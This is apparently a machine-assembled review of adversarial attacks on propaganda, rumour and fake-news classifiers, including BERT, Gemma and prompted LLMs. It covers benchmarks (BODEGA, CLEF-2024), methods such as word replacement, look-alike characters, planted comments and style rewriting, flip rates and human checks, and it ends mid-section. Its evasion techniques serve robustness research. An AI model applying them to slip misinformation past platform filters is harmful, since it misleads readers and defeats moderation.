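Longer texts are sometimes harder to attack because the evidence is spread over many words. BODEGA's rumour task uses whole Twitter threads, averaging about 146 words, and several posts may point to the same label. But the news articles in BODEGA's test for hyperpartisan outlets were even longer and were among the easiest texts to attack. An article repeats its message many times, so the attacking program can change a word in a minor sentence without affecting what the whole text conveys.

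### BODEGA: eight attacks on four classifiers

The 2024 version of BODEGA provides about 400 texts to attack in each of four tasks: hyperpartisan news, propaganda, fact-checking and rumours. Przybyła and colleagues ran eight existing attack methods against a BiLSTM, BERT and two sizes of Gemma, all trained on the same labels. Six of the methods replace words, one alters characters and one paraphrases whole sentences.

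The table shows averages over the four classifiers for the two tasks closest to this subject. Flips in either direction count, including those where a harmless sentence was relabelled "propaganda".

| Attack method | What it changes | Propaganda sentences: flip rate | Queries | Similarity of meaning | Rumour threads: flip rate | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic | Words | 84% | 887 | 0.65 | 53% | 2,605 |
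| PWWS | Words | 74% | 132 | 0.67 | 46% | 1,107 |
| BERT-ATTACK | Words | 72% | 76 | 0.69 | 62% | 860 |
| TextFooler | Words | 72% | 62 | 0.65 | 46% | 654 |
| SememePSO | Words | 68% | 100 | 0.67 | 26% | 330 |
| BAE | Words | 21% | 33 | 0.71 | 24% | 311 |
| DeepWordBug | Characters | 26% | 27 | 0.79 | 19% | 236 |
| SCPN | Whole sentences | 54% | 12 | 0.38 | 41% | 11 |

Word replacement was the most effective of the three kinds of change. The best methods changed the classifier's label for about three quarters or more of the propaganda sentences, and most of them needed fewer than 150 queries per sentence. Changing characters kept the text closer to the original but often failed to change the label. The older paraphrasing method needed few queries, but its output had little in common with the original.

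Small differences in design can greatly change how often an attack succeeds. BAE and BERT-ATTACK both use BERT to suggest replacements, but BAE flipped the classifier's decision on 21 per cent of the propaganda sentences and BERT-ATTACK on 72 per cent. A classifier that withstands one attack may therefore fail against a similar one, so a low flip rate is weak evidence of robustness unless the tester has tried several attacks.

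#### Propaganda that the classifier had caught

People who spread propaganda gain nothing when a harmless sentence gets flagged, so BODEGA has a second, targeted setting that uses only non-credible texts the classifier had labelled correctly. The next table gives the results in this setting for one word-based method (BERT-ATTACK) and the character-based one (DeepWordBug), with the average number of queries in brackets. The F1 scores are for the unaltered texts.

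| Target classifier | Propaganda: F1 | Words changed | Characters changed | Rumours: F1 | Words changed | Characters changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | 0.49 | 94% (50) | 72% (35) | 0.62 | 95% (131) | 91% (154) |
| BERT | 0.64 | 79% (100) | 64% (36) | 0.75 | 69% (366) | 56% (174) |
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | 0.63 | 85% (94) | 38% (36) | 0.76 | 93% (259) | 35% (162) |
| Gemma, 7 billion parameters | 0.68 | 78% (110) | 29% (35) | 0.72 | 100% (202) | 31% (156) |

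For these two tasks, the targeted setting was easier for the attacker. Against BERT, BERT-ATTACK flipped 44 per cent of all threads in the rumour task but 69 per cent of the rumours BERT had caught, and it needed half as many queries for the latter. Most texts in both tasks belong to the credible class, so a classifier probably defaults to that label when it finds no strong signs of the other. An attacker would then only have to remove a sign to get a rumour through, rather than add one as it must to have an ordinary thread flagged.

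The classifiers' F1 scores were far from perfect even before any attack. Judging from the published percentages, BERT caught about 75 of the 123 test sentences that contain propaganda. BERT-ATTACK flipped 59 of those 75, leaving 16. Recall therefore fell from 61 to 13 per cent, assuming that every altered sentence still contains its propaganda technique.

The flip rates for rumours also overstate what the author of a single post could achieve with this kind of change, because the program could change any word in a thread, including replies by other users. Someone who starts a rumour controls the first post and perhaps a few accounts that reply to it, but cannot edit what strangers wrote.

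#### Are larger models easier to fool?

Larger models were not consistently harder to attack, although their better grasp of language might be expected to make them less dependent on single words. The BiLSTM, by far the smallest model, was the weakest. Among the three pretrained models, BERT was the hardest to attack in three of the four tasks, judged by the highest BODEGA score that any method achieved. Its advantage was largest in fact-checking, where the best attack on the larger Gemma scored 0.52, 27 per cent higher than the 0.41 scored by the best attack on BERT. In the fourth task, hyperpartisan news, the larger Gemma was by far the most robust.

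The evidence from propaganda sentences is weak. The best scores were 0.50 for BERT and 0.55 and 0.53 for the two Gemma models. With only about 75 sentences in the test, gaps this small could easily be due to chance. The rumour results are stronger. BERT-ATTACK flipped 69 per cent of the threads BERT had caught, compared with 93 and 100 per cent of those the Gemma models had caught.

The ranking also depends on the kind of change. In the table, altered characters were much less effective against Gemma than against BERT, on both propaganda and rumours. In fact-checking, they flipped the verdict on 27 per cent of the false claims BERT had caught, but only 3 per cent of those the larger Gemma had caught. Gemma was probably trained on text with many more misspellings, so it can often recover the intended word. It is therefore too broad to conclude that larger models are easier to fool. Gemma's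 resistance to typos still does not make it safe, because an attacker can choose whichever method works best.

Przybyła and colleagues do not establish the cause. The models differed in training method as well as size. To save computing power, the researchers fine-tuned only a small set of added weights in the Gemma models, at reduced numerical precision, whereas they fine-tuned BERT in the usual way. Isolating the effect of size would require training several sizes of one model with the same method. The two Gemma models come close to that comparison, and the larger one was more vulnerable in fact-checking and rumour detection but less vulnerable in the other two tasks.

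### The 2024 competition

BODEGA's eight methods were a few years old and not designed for these tasks. *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6 on Robustness of Credibility* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of a competition in which six teams developed specialised attacks. The organisers reused BODEGA's four tasks and added a fifth, classifying whether a tweet supports a known false claim about COVID-19. The teams attacked the BiLSTM, BERT, and a RoBERTa model that the organisers had trained on altered texts to make it harder to fool. They received the classifiers' scores and could submit unlimited queries.

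The table shows the flip rates with BERT as the target, with the number of queries per text in brackets. The results are in the order of the final ranking, which used the average BODEGA score over all tasks and classifiers. OpenFact did not report its number of queries.

| Team | What it mainly changed | Propaganda sentences | COVID-19 tweets | Rumour threads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFact | Words | 97% | 91% | 78% |
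| TextTrojaners | Words, including deletions | 99% (4,097) | 98% (2,629) | 80% (10,619) |
| TurQUaz | Look-alike characters and split words | 68% (255) | 96% (103) | 38% (418) |
| Palöri | Words | 97% (65) | 96% (201) | 45% (1,077) |
| MMU_NLP | Look-alike characters or words | 47% (438) | 82% (142) | 37% (986) |
| SINAI | Look-alike characters | 43% (289) | 47% (32) | 14% (143) |
| *BERT-ATTACK, for comparison* | Words | 70% (80) | 74% (162) | 44% (774) |

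Three teams flipped nearly all the propaganda sentences, and four flipped more than 90 per cent of the COVID-19 tweets. The organisers link this progress to attackers making more queries, up to hundreds or thousands for each altered text. TextTrojaners did use that many, but Palöri flipped 97 per cent of the propaganda sentences with 65 queries each, fewer than BERT-ATTACK had needed for 70 per cent. Even 65 near-identical submissions might attract attention on a platform, however.

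The competition counted flips in both directions, and 293 of the 416 sentences in the propaganda task contain no propaganda. This makes little difference to the highest rates. If 97 per cent of all sentences flipped, at least four in five of the propaganda sentences BERT had caught must have flipped too, even if all the sentences that didn't flip were among them. But SINAI's 43 per cent could consist largely of sentences without propaganda that BERT newly flagged.

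SINAI's look-alike characters flipped BERT's decision on 97 per cent of fact-checking texts, SINAI's best result by far. Much of the success of altered characters on this task may come from making the classifier reject true claims. In BODEGA, DeepWordBug's altered characters had flipped 53 per cent of all fact-checking texts but only 27 per cent of the false claims BERT had caught. A damaged name or date no longer matches the evidence, so the classifier is probably more likely to reject a true claim than to accept a false one.

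The COVID-19 result is a fairly weak test of the classifier, because the organisers had only 1,130 labelled tweets to train it, compared with more than 12,000 sentences for propaganda. A model trained on so few examples is likely to depend on a few telling words. Rumour threads remained the hardest task. Even TextTrojaners, with more than 10,000 queries per thread, failed on a fifth of them.

### When people read the altered texts

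Changing a classifier's decision counts as a successful attack only if the text keeps its meaning. The BODEGA score estimates this automatically, so the organisers also had people check it. They drew 100 successful changes at random from each team's attacks on the hardened RoBERTa in the fact-checking task. Two people, one from the participating teams and one from the organisers, compared each of the 600 altered texts with its original and decided whether it had the same meaning, had a different meaning, or made no sense. A third person settled disagreements.

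The last column of the table is the flip rate multiplied by the share of flips that kept the meaning. It estimates how often each team produced a successful adversarial example, one that changes the classifier's decision but keeps the text's meaning.

| Team | Flip rate | Similarity of meaning, by program | Meaning kept, by people | Flips with meaning kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SINAI | 50% | 0.89 | 99% | 50% |
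| MMU_NLP | 68% | 0.78 | 96% | 65% |
| TurQUaz | 100% | 0.75 | 62% | 62% |
| Palöri | 100% | 0.68 | 14% | 14% |
| OpenFact | 100% | 0.82 | 11% | 11% |
| TextTrojaners | 100% | 0.84 | 7% | 7% |

This nearly reverses the ranking. The two winners flipped the classifier's decision on every text, but around nine in ten of their changes altered or destroyed the meaning. The three teams that used look-alike characters produced several times as many valid adversarial examples, although two of them flipped fewer decisions.

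The human raters agreed only moderately on the first reading, with a kappa of 0.52. This may affect the figures in the middle of the table, but it cannot explain a gap between 99 and 7 per cent.

#### What went wrong with the words

Word-based attacks often use a language model to suggest replacements that fit the sentence, but these can change its meaning. In *Palöri at CheckThat! 2024 Shared Task 6*, He, Song and Massey (2024) give the example of "I love you", where the model may suggest "miss", "forgive" or "hate" in place of "love". Palöri's second method therefore took its candidates from a list of related words where it could. Related words can also be opposites, however, and people still found the meaning intact in only 14 per cent of the sampled texts.

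Lewoniewski, Stolarski and colleagues (2024), in *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024*, examined a sample of their own changes. About half introduced false information, for example by replacing "professional athlete" with "professional maid". A quarter reversed the statement, for example by saying that *Grease* "did include a soundtrack" when the original said it had none. Another tenth failed for other reasons, such as stray French words, and about 15 per cent fully preserved the meaning. The team notes that its texts averaged six sentences across all tasks, so most of a text usually kept its meaning even if one sentence did not.

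In some of these flips, the classifier is right to change its answer. In one BODEGA example, the evidence describes *Hannah and Her Sisters* as a 1986 film. The attack changed "1986" to "1987" in the claim, a single character in more than 200. The altered claim is false, so a classifier that accepted the original should reject the new version, but the benchmark counts that change as a successful attack.

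The program that rates meaning did not detect these failures. It gave TextTrojaners' changes an average of 0.84 and MMU_NLP's 0.78, although people accepted 7 per cent of TextTrojaners' changes and 96 per cent of MMU_NLP's. The part of the BODEGA score meant to penalise changes of meaning therefore favoured the team with the worse record, which makes any ranking of attacks by this score doubtful, at least for fact-checking.

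#### How far the correction applies

Fact-checking is the hardest test for word replacement because one wrong name or year can make a true claim false, and the organisers chose it for that reason. A sentence with "traitors" and "every true son of Norland" would still be propaganda if its crime figure changed from 12 to 13 per cent. The share of valid flips is probably higher than 7 or 11 per cent for propaganda sentences and COVID-19 tweets, but nobody checked either by hand in the competition. The flip rates of 91 to 99 per cent in those tasks are so far only upper limits, and the true rates could be far lower.

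There is some evidence from BODEGA itself. Przybyła and colleagues read 80 altered texts, 20 from each task, from BERT-ATTACK's attempts on the BiLSTM. They sorted them by the most important kind of change:

| Kind of change | Propaganda sentences | Rumour threads | Fact-checking | Hyperpartisan news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | 10 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Typing or punctuation | 5 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
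| Grammar | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Small change of meaning | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Change limited to minor sentences | – | 2 | – | 13 |
| Large change of meaning | 0 | 8 | 5 | 1 |

By their standard, 66 of the 80 changes (82.5 per cent) preserved enough of the meaning for the original label to hold. All 20 propaganda sentences passed, but only 12 of the 20 rumour threads did. Replies in a thread tend to drift from the first post without repeating its content, so changing one word in that post can alter what the whole thread is about.

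These are the best cases, because the researchers chose the 20 texts with the highest BODEGA scores in each task. The BiLSTM was also the easiest target, so the program could often stop after a small change. It has to change more to defeat a stronger classifier. The sample supports the view that valid word changes are much easier to find for propaganda than for factual claims. It is weaker evidence that they can be found for tweets, since 40 per cent of even the best rumour examples had lost the original meaning.

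#### Look-alikes and the reader's eye

The people who judged the texts with look-alike characters saw both versions side by side, with the differences highlighted. The 99 per cent figure therefore reflects their confirmation that the altered text meant the same, which is to be expected when every word is still legible. The organisers take the figure as a sign that such characters can deceive the eye, but it would take a test without highlighting to find out whether someone scrolling through a feed would notice an odd letter.

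The organisers also caution that readers may ignore a post that looks distorted or artificial, which the BODEGA score does not measure. A propagandist wants people to believe and share a post, so getting it past the filter achieves little if its spelling makes it look like spam. TurQUaz's results suggest this problem. The team split words with spaces as well as replacing characters, and the judges classed many of its altered texts as making no sense.

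For COVID-19 tweets, the three teams that altered characters may still have the most informative results. They changed the classifier's label on 47 to 96 per cent of tweets, using 32 to 142 queries per tweet. People checked these kinds of change in only one task, and found that they mostly kept the meaning.

### Attacks that learn from earlier attempts

All the attack programs described so far start afresh with every text. An organisation that posts propaganda every day could do better by remembering what worked. Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024) simulated this in *Know Thine Enemy* with XARELLO, an attack program that learns the weaknesses of one classifier. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from the rewards it receives. Each action replaces one token, and the reward is larger when the classifier's score moves further towards the opposite decision.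 After training on a few thousand texts, XARELLO applies what it has learned to new ones.

XARELLO flipped 91 per cent of the propaganda sentences that BERT had caught, using an average of 53 queries, while BERT-ATTACK flipped 79 per cent and used 100. For rumour threads, XARELLO flipped 88 per cent with 223 queries, and BERT-ATTACK flipped 69 per cent with 366. The smaller Gemma was even more vulnerable: XARELLO flipped every rumour thread that Gemma had caught, with 46 queries each. An untrained version of XARELLO did less well in every test, so the gain comes from learning and not just from the way the program searches.

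XARELLO worked less well on long news articles. Across all articles, it changed BERT's classification of 58 per cent, compared with 97 per cent for BERT-ATTACK. An article has thousands of possible replacements, and XARELLO was trained with only a few changes at a time, so it often failed to find a combination that worked.

#### The cost of practice

The researchers argue that XARELLO makes attacks more realistic, because a platform is more likely to let someone send 5 similar messages than 133. Those figures are averages for fact-checking with the BiLSTM as the target, and they exclude the queries sent to the same classifier during practice.

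According to the published training schedule, XARELLO was trained for the propaganda task on 2,920 sentences 20 times over, with 5 to 25 attempts per sentence each time. This implies at least 292,000 queries and possibly up to 1.46 million. With BERT as the target, the trained program needs about 47 fewer queries per propaganda sentence than BERT-ATTACK. The queries saved would therefore offset those used in training after roughly 6,000 posts at the earliest.

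A large propaganda operation might well publish that many. But it would also need a classifier that returns scores for hundreds of thousands of test messages and then stays the same long enough for what the operation learned to remain useful. Przybyła and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on how often a platform updates its models. An operation with years of experience would know some weaknesses without this training, but much less precisely than XARELLO can learn them from exact scores.

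#### What XARELLO learned

The researchers read 67 of the propaganda sentences that XARELLO had used to fool BERT. Many changes replaced part of a word and produced a non-word, such as "hypoclipically" for "hypocritically". A hurried reader may not notice, because the first and last letters contribute most to recognising a word. Other changes produced sentences that nobody would publish, such as those with "from the my us" in place of "from the american people".

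A third kind of change removed emotional language. "Vicious comments" became "comments", and "that type of injustice" became "that type of work". In some of these cases, the classifier was arguably right to change its decision, because a sentence without its loaded words may no longer contain a propaganda technique. The new decision then shows that the classifier responds to the feature it was trained to find. An attacker could still benefit if the toned-down post conveyed the same political message, but the post would be less persuasive.

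### BeamAttack and the price of a near-perfect flip rate

Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025), the members of TextTrojaners, later described their method more fully in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*. They explain that most word-based programs commit to one change at a time, which can lead to unnecessary edits. BeamAttack follows several partly altered versions of a text in parallel and drops the least promising ones after each step. It can also delete a word or leave it unchanged. From the versions that flip the decision, it selects the one closest to the original by BLEURT score.

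The paper's abstract gives a success rate of over 99 per cent, but the overall rate in its results is 97 per cent, or 6,503 successful changes. The program flipped 80 per cent of rumour threads when attacking BERT and 87 per cent when attacking the hardened RoBERTa. It flipped at least 97 per cent of the texts in every other combination of task and classifier.

About 2,350 of the successful changes, or 36 per cent, replaced just one word. This confirms on a larger scale that single words often decide the outcome. The program inserted "facts" into 559 of the altered texts and "advertisement" into 488, often where they made no sense. Fazla and colleagues suspect that the classifiers had learned to treat these words as signs of factual and commercial text, respectively. They did not test this, but a program that selects words only by their effect on the score would probably find such associations.

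The attack can also be expected to produce nonsense. In one example, it changed a statement that the band Rage Against the Machine "stopped being together" to "stopped being pants". People checked 100 of the altered texts in the competition and found that 63 had changed in meaning, 30 were nonsensical and 7 were sound. Fazla and colleagues attribute the changes in meaning to the language model that suggests the words, and much of the nonsense to the option of deleting words.

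In a trial on 30 propaganda sentences, BeamAttack changed the hardened RoBERTa's verdict on every one, using about 1,300 queries per sentence. Raising this to 16,500 increased the average similarity of meaning between the original and altered sentences only from 0.56 to 0.63. Even this gain is uncertain, because the similarity measure matched human judgement poorly in fact-checking.

### Old targets and newer models

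The classifiers attacked in these studies are dated. BERT was released in 2018 and the Gemma models in early 2024, and BeamAttack's 2025 evaluation still used the three classifiers from the 2024 competition. None of the tests involved a prompted model, let alone one as capable as GPT-5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, which *ProBel* compared on unaltered propaganda.

We can only guess from Gemma's results how such models would respond to these attacks. If the trend in the character tests continued, typos and perhaps look-alike characters would affect them less. The word tests are less encouraging, since Gemma was often at least as easy to fool as BERT. But Gemma was fine-tuned on the same small datasets as BERT and could have learned the same accidental associations between words and labels. A prompted model has not had that training, so replacing "homes" with "houses" may affect it less, although its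 answers may vary more with wording for other reasons. Most of the attack programs also need a numerical score to tell whether a change has helped, and a prompted model may return only a label.

The attackers' tools were dated too. Most took replacements from BERT, RoBERTa or lists of synonyms. In the competition, TurQUaz also used two larger language models, Llama 3 and Mistral, to paraphrase texts or choose words to change, but its simpler search with altered characters worked better. The main weakness of the word-based attacks in 2024 was that they failed to preserve a sentence's meaning, and newer models are better at this.

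It is also unclear how well a change that fools one classifier works on another. Przybyła and colleagues regard adversarial examples as specific to the classifier attacked, and expect platforms to use newer designs and private training data. In the BODEGA paper, they expect classifiers built on the same pretrained model to share its weaknesses. If so, an attacker could search for weaknesses on a public copy of that model, where queries are free and unlimited, and send the platform only the finished post.

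## Attacks that rewrite posts or add replies

Besides swapping a few words, an attacker can get a post past a filter by rewriting whole sentences, changing the tone, or leaving the post alone and changing the replies around it. Alsmadi, Ahmad and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Social Network Text Processing Applications*, call adding, deleting or paraphrasing sentences a sentence-level attack. An attacker has more freedom with sentences than with single words, but a longer rewrite is more likely to lose the original message.

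### Recycled troll tweets

In an early test on tweets, during the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, Jachim, Sharevski and Treebridge (2020), in *TrollHunter [Evader]*, built a classifier for trolling tweets and then a program to evade it. They counted a tweet as trolling if it seemed meant to deceive people and stir up conflict in order to manipulate opinion about the pandemic, so the category overlaps with both propaganda and disinformation. Two researchers labelled 25,000 tweets by hand, with an agreement (kappa) of 0.83, and found that about 3 per cent were trolling. The classifier, a linear model that used words, hashtags and sentiment, caught 69.8 per cent of the trolling tweets.

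The evasion program deleted the words and hashtags most typical of trolling or replaced them with others common in tweets. The classifier's recall fell from 69.8 to 41.9 per cent, a loss of 28 percentage points. The paper reports the relative loss, a 40 per cent decrease in the classifier's ability to identify trolling.

The attack may not account for all of this drop. The 69.8 per cent comes from tests on the labelled tweets, while the evasion test used 100,000 new ones, on which the classifier might have done worse even without the attack. Precision also fell, from 75 to 45 per cent. If the only change had been four in ten of the caught tweets escaping, precision would have fallen only to about 65 per cent. The researchers also chose which words to replace with the help of the labelled tweets used to train the classifier, an advantage an outsider would not have.

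Some recycled tweets had probably also stopped being trolling. In the paper's example, the program replaced "#trumpvirus" with "#coronavirus" and deleted "#chinesevirus". Such hashtags were among the researchers' criteria for labelling a tweet as trolling, so a person might label the new version differently. Jachim and colleagues found that roughly 10 per cent of the recycled tweets made no sense, but they still counted recycled tweets as trolling when calculating the published recall.

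### Misleading replies

Some detectors use the replies to a post as well as its text, because readers often express doubt about false stories. Le, Wang and Lee (2020), in *MALCOM*, tested whether an attacker could mislead such detectors by adding comments, which anyone with an account can do. The comments leave the article or post unchanged, so its correct label stays the same. This avoids the problem that spoiled most of the word replacements in the 2024 competition.

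Malcom is a text generator trained to write comments that resemble real ones, fit the headline and push a detector towards a chosen answer. Le and colleagues tested it on GossipCop, which contains 4,792 true and false articles, mostly about celebrities, with comments from Twitter, and on 5,476 items from the rumour dataset PHEME. They trained the generator against one detector they had full access to, and it fooled that detector in 98 per cent of cases on GossipCop and 97 per cent on PHEME. They then tested the method on five other detectors, without using their internals or querying them during the search. It succeeded in 88 to 96 per cent of cases on GossipCop and 76 to 89 per cent on PHEME.

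That is some evidence that an attack on one classifier can work on another, but the conditions favoured the attack. All the detectors were trained on the same data and encoded the articles with the same language model. The articles also had no other comments, so the detector's only information about readers' reactions came from the attacker. Le and colleagues then tested articles that already had up to 20 comments, with full access to the detector. Malcom still succeeded at least 80 per cent of the time when it added four comments for every ten existing ones.

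Copying a real comment from a related article with the desired label, which requires no trained generator, misled the same five detectors in 64 to 82 per cent of cases. The detectors were therefore vulnerable largely because they gave a few comments so much weight, and less because of anything special about the comments Malcom generated.

Le and colleagues also asked people recruited online to tell Malcom's comments from human ones. Participants recognised a comment as machine-written in 61 per cent of 46 responses, and picked the machine-written one from a pair in 54 per cent of 120. Neither result differs reliably from guessing, but the first test was small, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 47 to 75 per cent.

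Later attacks apply the same idea with newer tools. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems*, a July 2026 survey by Wei, Hu and colleagues, lists several in which large language models write the comments, and one that selects real users' comments instead. None of these attacks affect a filter that receives only the post. Detectors that also use replies or links between accounts tend to cope better with new campaigns, but outsiders can tamper with this extra information.

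### Rewriting with at most 50 attempts

Most of the attacks in BODEGA and the 2024 competition had no query limit. In *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024) allowed only 50 queries per text, because they estimate that social-media platforms let a user submit between 10 and 100 posts a day. They tested their own program, TREPAT, under this limit and presented it at the EMNLP conference in 2025.

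TREPAT has a language model rephrase a passage, then splits the rephrasing into individual changes. In one of the paper's examples, the model changed "rise of food prices" to "surge in food prices" and "discontent" to "unease". The full version tests these changes separately and in combination, guided by the classifier's score. A simple version submits each rephrasing as it is.

The table gives flip rates with BERT as the target classifier. The rates without a limit come from the BODEGA tests and the 2024 competition.

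| Attack | Propaganda sentences: no limit | 50 queries | Rumour threads: no limit | 50 queries | News articles: no limit | 50 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-ATTACK | 70% | 35% | 44% | 5% | 97% | 0% |
| BeamAttack | 99% | 24% | 80% | 4% | at least 97% | 0% |
| TREPAT, full | – | 39% | – | 14% | – | 19% |
| TREPAT, simple | – | 56% | – | 17% | – | 30% |

The 50-query limit halved BERT-ATTACK's flip rate on single sentences and almost stopped it on longer texts. On a news article, the attack uses all 50 queries looking for influential words before it tries any replacements. BeamAttack's flip rate fell even more, although the researchers also gave it a narrower search than it had in the competition.

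TREPAT did far better than the older methods on long texts, but on propaganda sentences the full version changed the classifier's verdict on only 17 more of the 416 sentences than BERT-ATTACK did. It needed fewer queries, an average of 28 compared with 40. The simple version succeeded on more sentences than the full version but altered them much more, with an average computer-rated similarity of meaning of 0.54, compared with 0.71. When the researchers varied the query limit, TREPAT had the best average BODEGA score at limits from 10 to 100. BeamAttack's longer search gave it a better score only at 250.

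The propaganda sentences come from news articles, so the rumour threads are the only social-media posts in this test. TREPAT flipped the labels of 14 to 17 per cent of these threads, far below the 80 per cent that BeamAttack had reached without a limit. All these rates count flips in both directions.

An attacker on a platform would probably not achieve even 14 to 17 per cent. TREPAT needs the classifier's numerical score after every attempt, and platform users do not see that score. Przybyła and colleagues designed it this way so that platforms could test their filters with it but attackers could not use it directly. Fifty attempts at one text would also use half of an account's daily post allowance at the upper estimate, and exceed it at the lower one.

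#### What two linguists preferred

The researchers also checked whether the altered texts kept their meaning. They selected 350 cases in which both TREPAT and the best older method had changed the decision. Two linguists saw the original and both altered versions in random order, without knowing which method had produced each one. They chose the version that kept the meaning better and the one that sounded more natural. The table gives the share of clear choices that went to TREPAT.

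| | Propaganda sentences | Fact-checking | Rumour threads | News articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 165 | 100 | 41 | 44 |
| Meaning kept better | 64% | 66% | 69% | 75% |
| More natural | 53% | 40% | 52% | 59% |

TREPAT changed "verified facts" to "confirmed data" in a sentence about the *Guardian*, while BERT-ATTACK replaced the newspaper's name with "forward". TREPAT also made mistakes, such as the repetition in "sincerely-held belief beliefs".

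When both linguists made a clear choice about the same case, they agreed 75 per cent of the time on meaning and 63 per cent on naturalness, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Their preferences do not show that TREPAT's versions kept the original meaning, because the preferred version can be the better of two bad ones. TREPAT's flip rates are therefore upper limits on the rate of flips that preserved meaning, and they lack the correction that judges' decisions made possible in the 2024 competition.

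The rewriting models were small, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, and size made little consistent difference within that range. They often replaced crude or sensitive wording with euphemisms that strayed too far from the original. This limits their use for propaganda, which depends on such wording. Asking for a different register worked slightly better than just asking for a rephrasing. This was an early sign that the target classifiers depended on style.

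### News articles in another publisher's style

Many false-news detectors deliberately use writing style because reputable outlets tend to write in a balanced tone and unreliable ones in a sensational tone, and some psychologists hold that people use different language when they lie. *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News* (2019), by Schuster and colleagues, examines machine-generated text, for which this reasoning fails. A language model produces true and false sentences by the same process, so style does little to distinguish them. Style may still reveal that a machine wrote the text, but publishers can use machines for honest reports too.

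In *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*, Wu, Guo and Hooi (2023) measured how much detectors depend on style. They used three collections of news articles, each half real and half fake: 450 from PolitiFact, 7,916 from GossipCop and 7,500 from LUN, the dataset in which Rashkin and colleagues labelled every article by its outlet. Wu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite the real test articles in the style of a tabloid and the fake ones in that of a mainstream outlet, and they report that such rewriting generally preserved the content.

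The researchers tested 13 detectors. The table shows macro-F1 scores (0 to 100) for four of them and for SheepDog, which they developed in response.

| Detector | PolitiFact: original | Restyled | GossipCop: original | Restyled | LUN: original | Restyled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | 85.0 | 72.3 | 74.5 | 69.0 | 81.0 | 56.4 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 87.4 | 76.2 | 74.1 | 71.0 | 82.1 | 52.5 |
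| GPT-3.5, prompted | 69.6 | 42.1 | 56.3 | 39.6 | 80.0 | 59.6 |
| Llama 2 13B, prompted | 63.2 | 33.2 | 53.5 | 25.8 | 71.0 | 32.6 |
| SheepDog | 88.4 | 81.0 | 75.8 | 74.5 | 93.0 | 85.6 |

The largest drop given in the abstract, 38 per cent, is Llama 2's loss on LUN. This figure is in percentage points, unlike the 40 per cent for TrollHunter, and amounts to 54 per cent of the original score.

Random guessing would score about 50 here, yet Llama 2 scored as low as 26. Wu and colleagues swapped the styles of real and false stories, so a detector that relies on style is usually wrong. This makes the test good at exposing reliance on style but too severe as a simulation of an attack, because someone who spreads false stories can rewrite them but cannot make honest newspapers write like tabloids.

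Reliance on style also differed greatly between the datasets. RoBERTa lost 3 points on GossipCop and 30 on LUN. LUN's labels are based on the outlet, which probably explains much of the larger drop there.

#### How SheepDog learns to ignore style

SheepDog is a RoBERTa model with a different training procedure. For each training article, a language model writes one version in a sober tone and one in an emotional or sensational tone. Training then reduces the sum of three penalties:

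Total penalty = L_news + L_style + L_attr

- **L_news** is high when the classifier gives the original article the wrong label.
- **L_style** is high when its output for the two rewritten versions differs from its output for the original.
- **L_attr** is high when it fails to predict why an article is fake, for example because it lacks credible sources. A language model supplies these reasons for the training articles.

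This recovered about 5 of the 11 points that RoBERTa had lost on the restyled PolitiFact articles. On GossipCop and LUN, SheepDog scored higher on restyled articles than RoBERTa did on the originals. Nearly all of the gain came from the rewritten training articles. The score on restyled LUN articles was 53.3 without them and 84.8 without the reasons. SheepDog also did well when Llama 2 instead of GPT-3.5 supplied the rewritten articles and reasons, so it had not merely learned to recognise GPT-3.5's writing.

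The result on LUN needs some caution. Wu and colleagues attribute the large gain to the test set's outlets not appearing in the training set, but elsewhere they say they split the data randomly. A random split could put the same outlets in both sets.

None of this applies directly to propaganda, where style is part of the evidence. Rewriting the Norland post as "Crime fell 12 per cent this year, and the government takes credit for it" would remove the insult and the appeal to patriotism, so a classifier trained to give both versions the same label would mislabel one of them.

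### News articles in another emotional tone

*Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks* (Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth, January 2026) uses the same three datasets and changes only the emotional tone of the articles. A language model rewrote each article in a positive, negative or neutral tone, with instructions to preserve the facts.

The first test made real articles sound negative and fake ones sound positive, because earlier research had linked negative language with fake news. The second test made every article neutral. The table gives macro-F1 for both tests, with dashes where the paper has no result. AdSent is the researchers' own detector.

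| Detector | PolitiFact: original | Opposite tone | Neutral | GossipCop: original | Opposite tone | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 81.3 | 59.8 | – | 74.1 | 58.0 | – |
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned | – | – | 67.0 | – | – | 70.4 |
| SheepDog | 89.9 | 78.4 | 83.0 | 77.1 | 70.6 | 39.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 72.7 | 67.7 | 59.3 | 54.4 | 50.4 | 48.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, prompted | 58.4 | 53.3 | 52.5 | 46.8 | 41.4 | 37.1 |
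| AdSent | 89.9 | – | 87.8 | – | – | 78.3 |

RoBERTa lost 22 points on PolitiFact and 16 on GossipCop. SheepDog's training against changes of style protected it only partly against changes of tone.

Tahmasebi and colleagues conclude that detectors tend to classify neutral articles as real, and this holds for the prompted models. Llama 3.1 detected 267 of the 792 fake GossipCop articles in their original form, but classified 128 of those as real after a neutral rewrite. Each article was rewritten only once, without feedback from the detector. The model also detected 62 rewritten fake articles that it had missed in their original form, so its recall fell only from 34 to 25 per cent. Part of the effect is the model's inconsistency between versions of the same article.

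SheepDog, by contrast, flagged almost every neutral GossipCop article as fake. It caught 96 per cent of the fake articles but recognised only 7 per cent of the real ones, so its F1 collapsed. That would be a serious problem for a platform, but it would not help someone spreading false stories. A fall in F1 can therefore mean either that an attack has succeeded or that the detector has started to raise false alarms.

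#### How AdSent removes the tone

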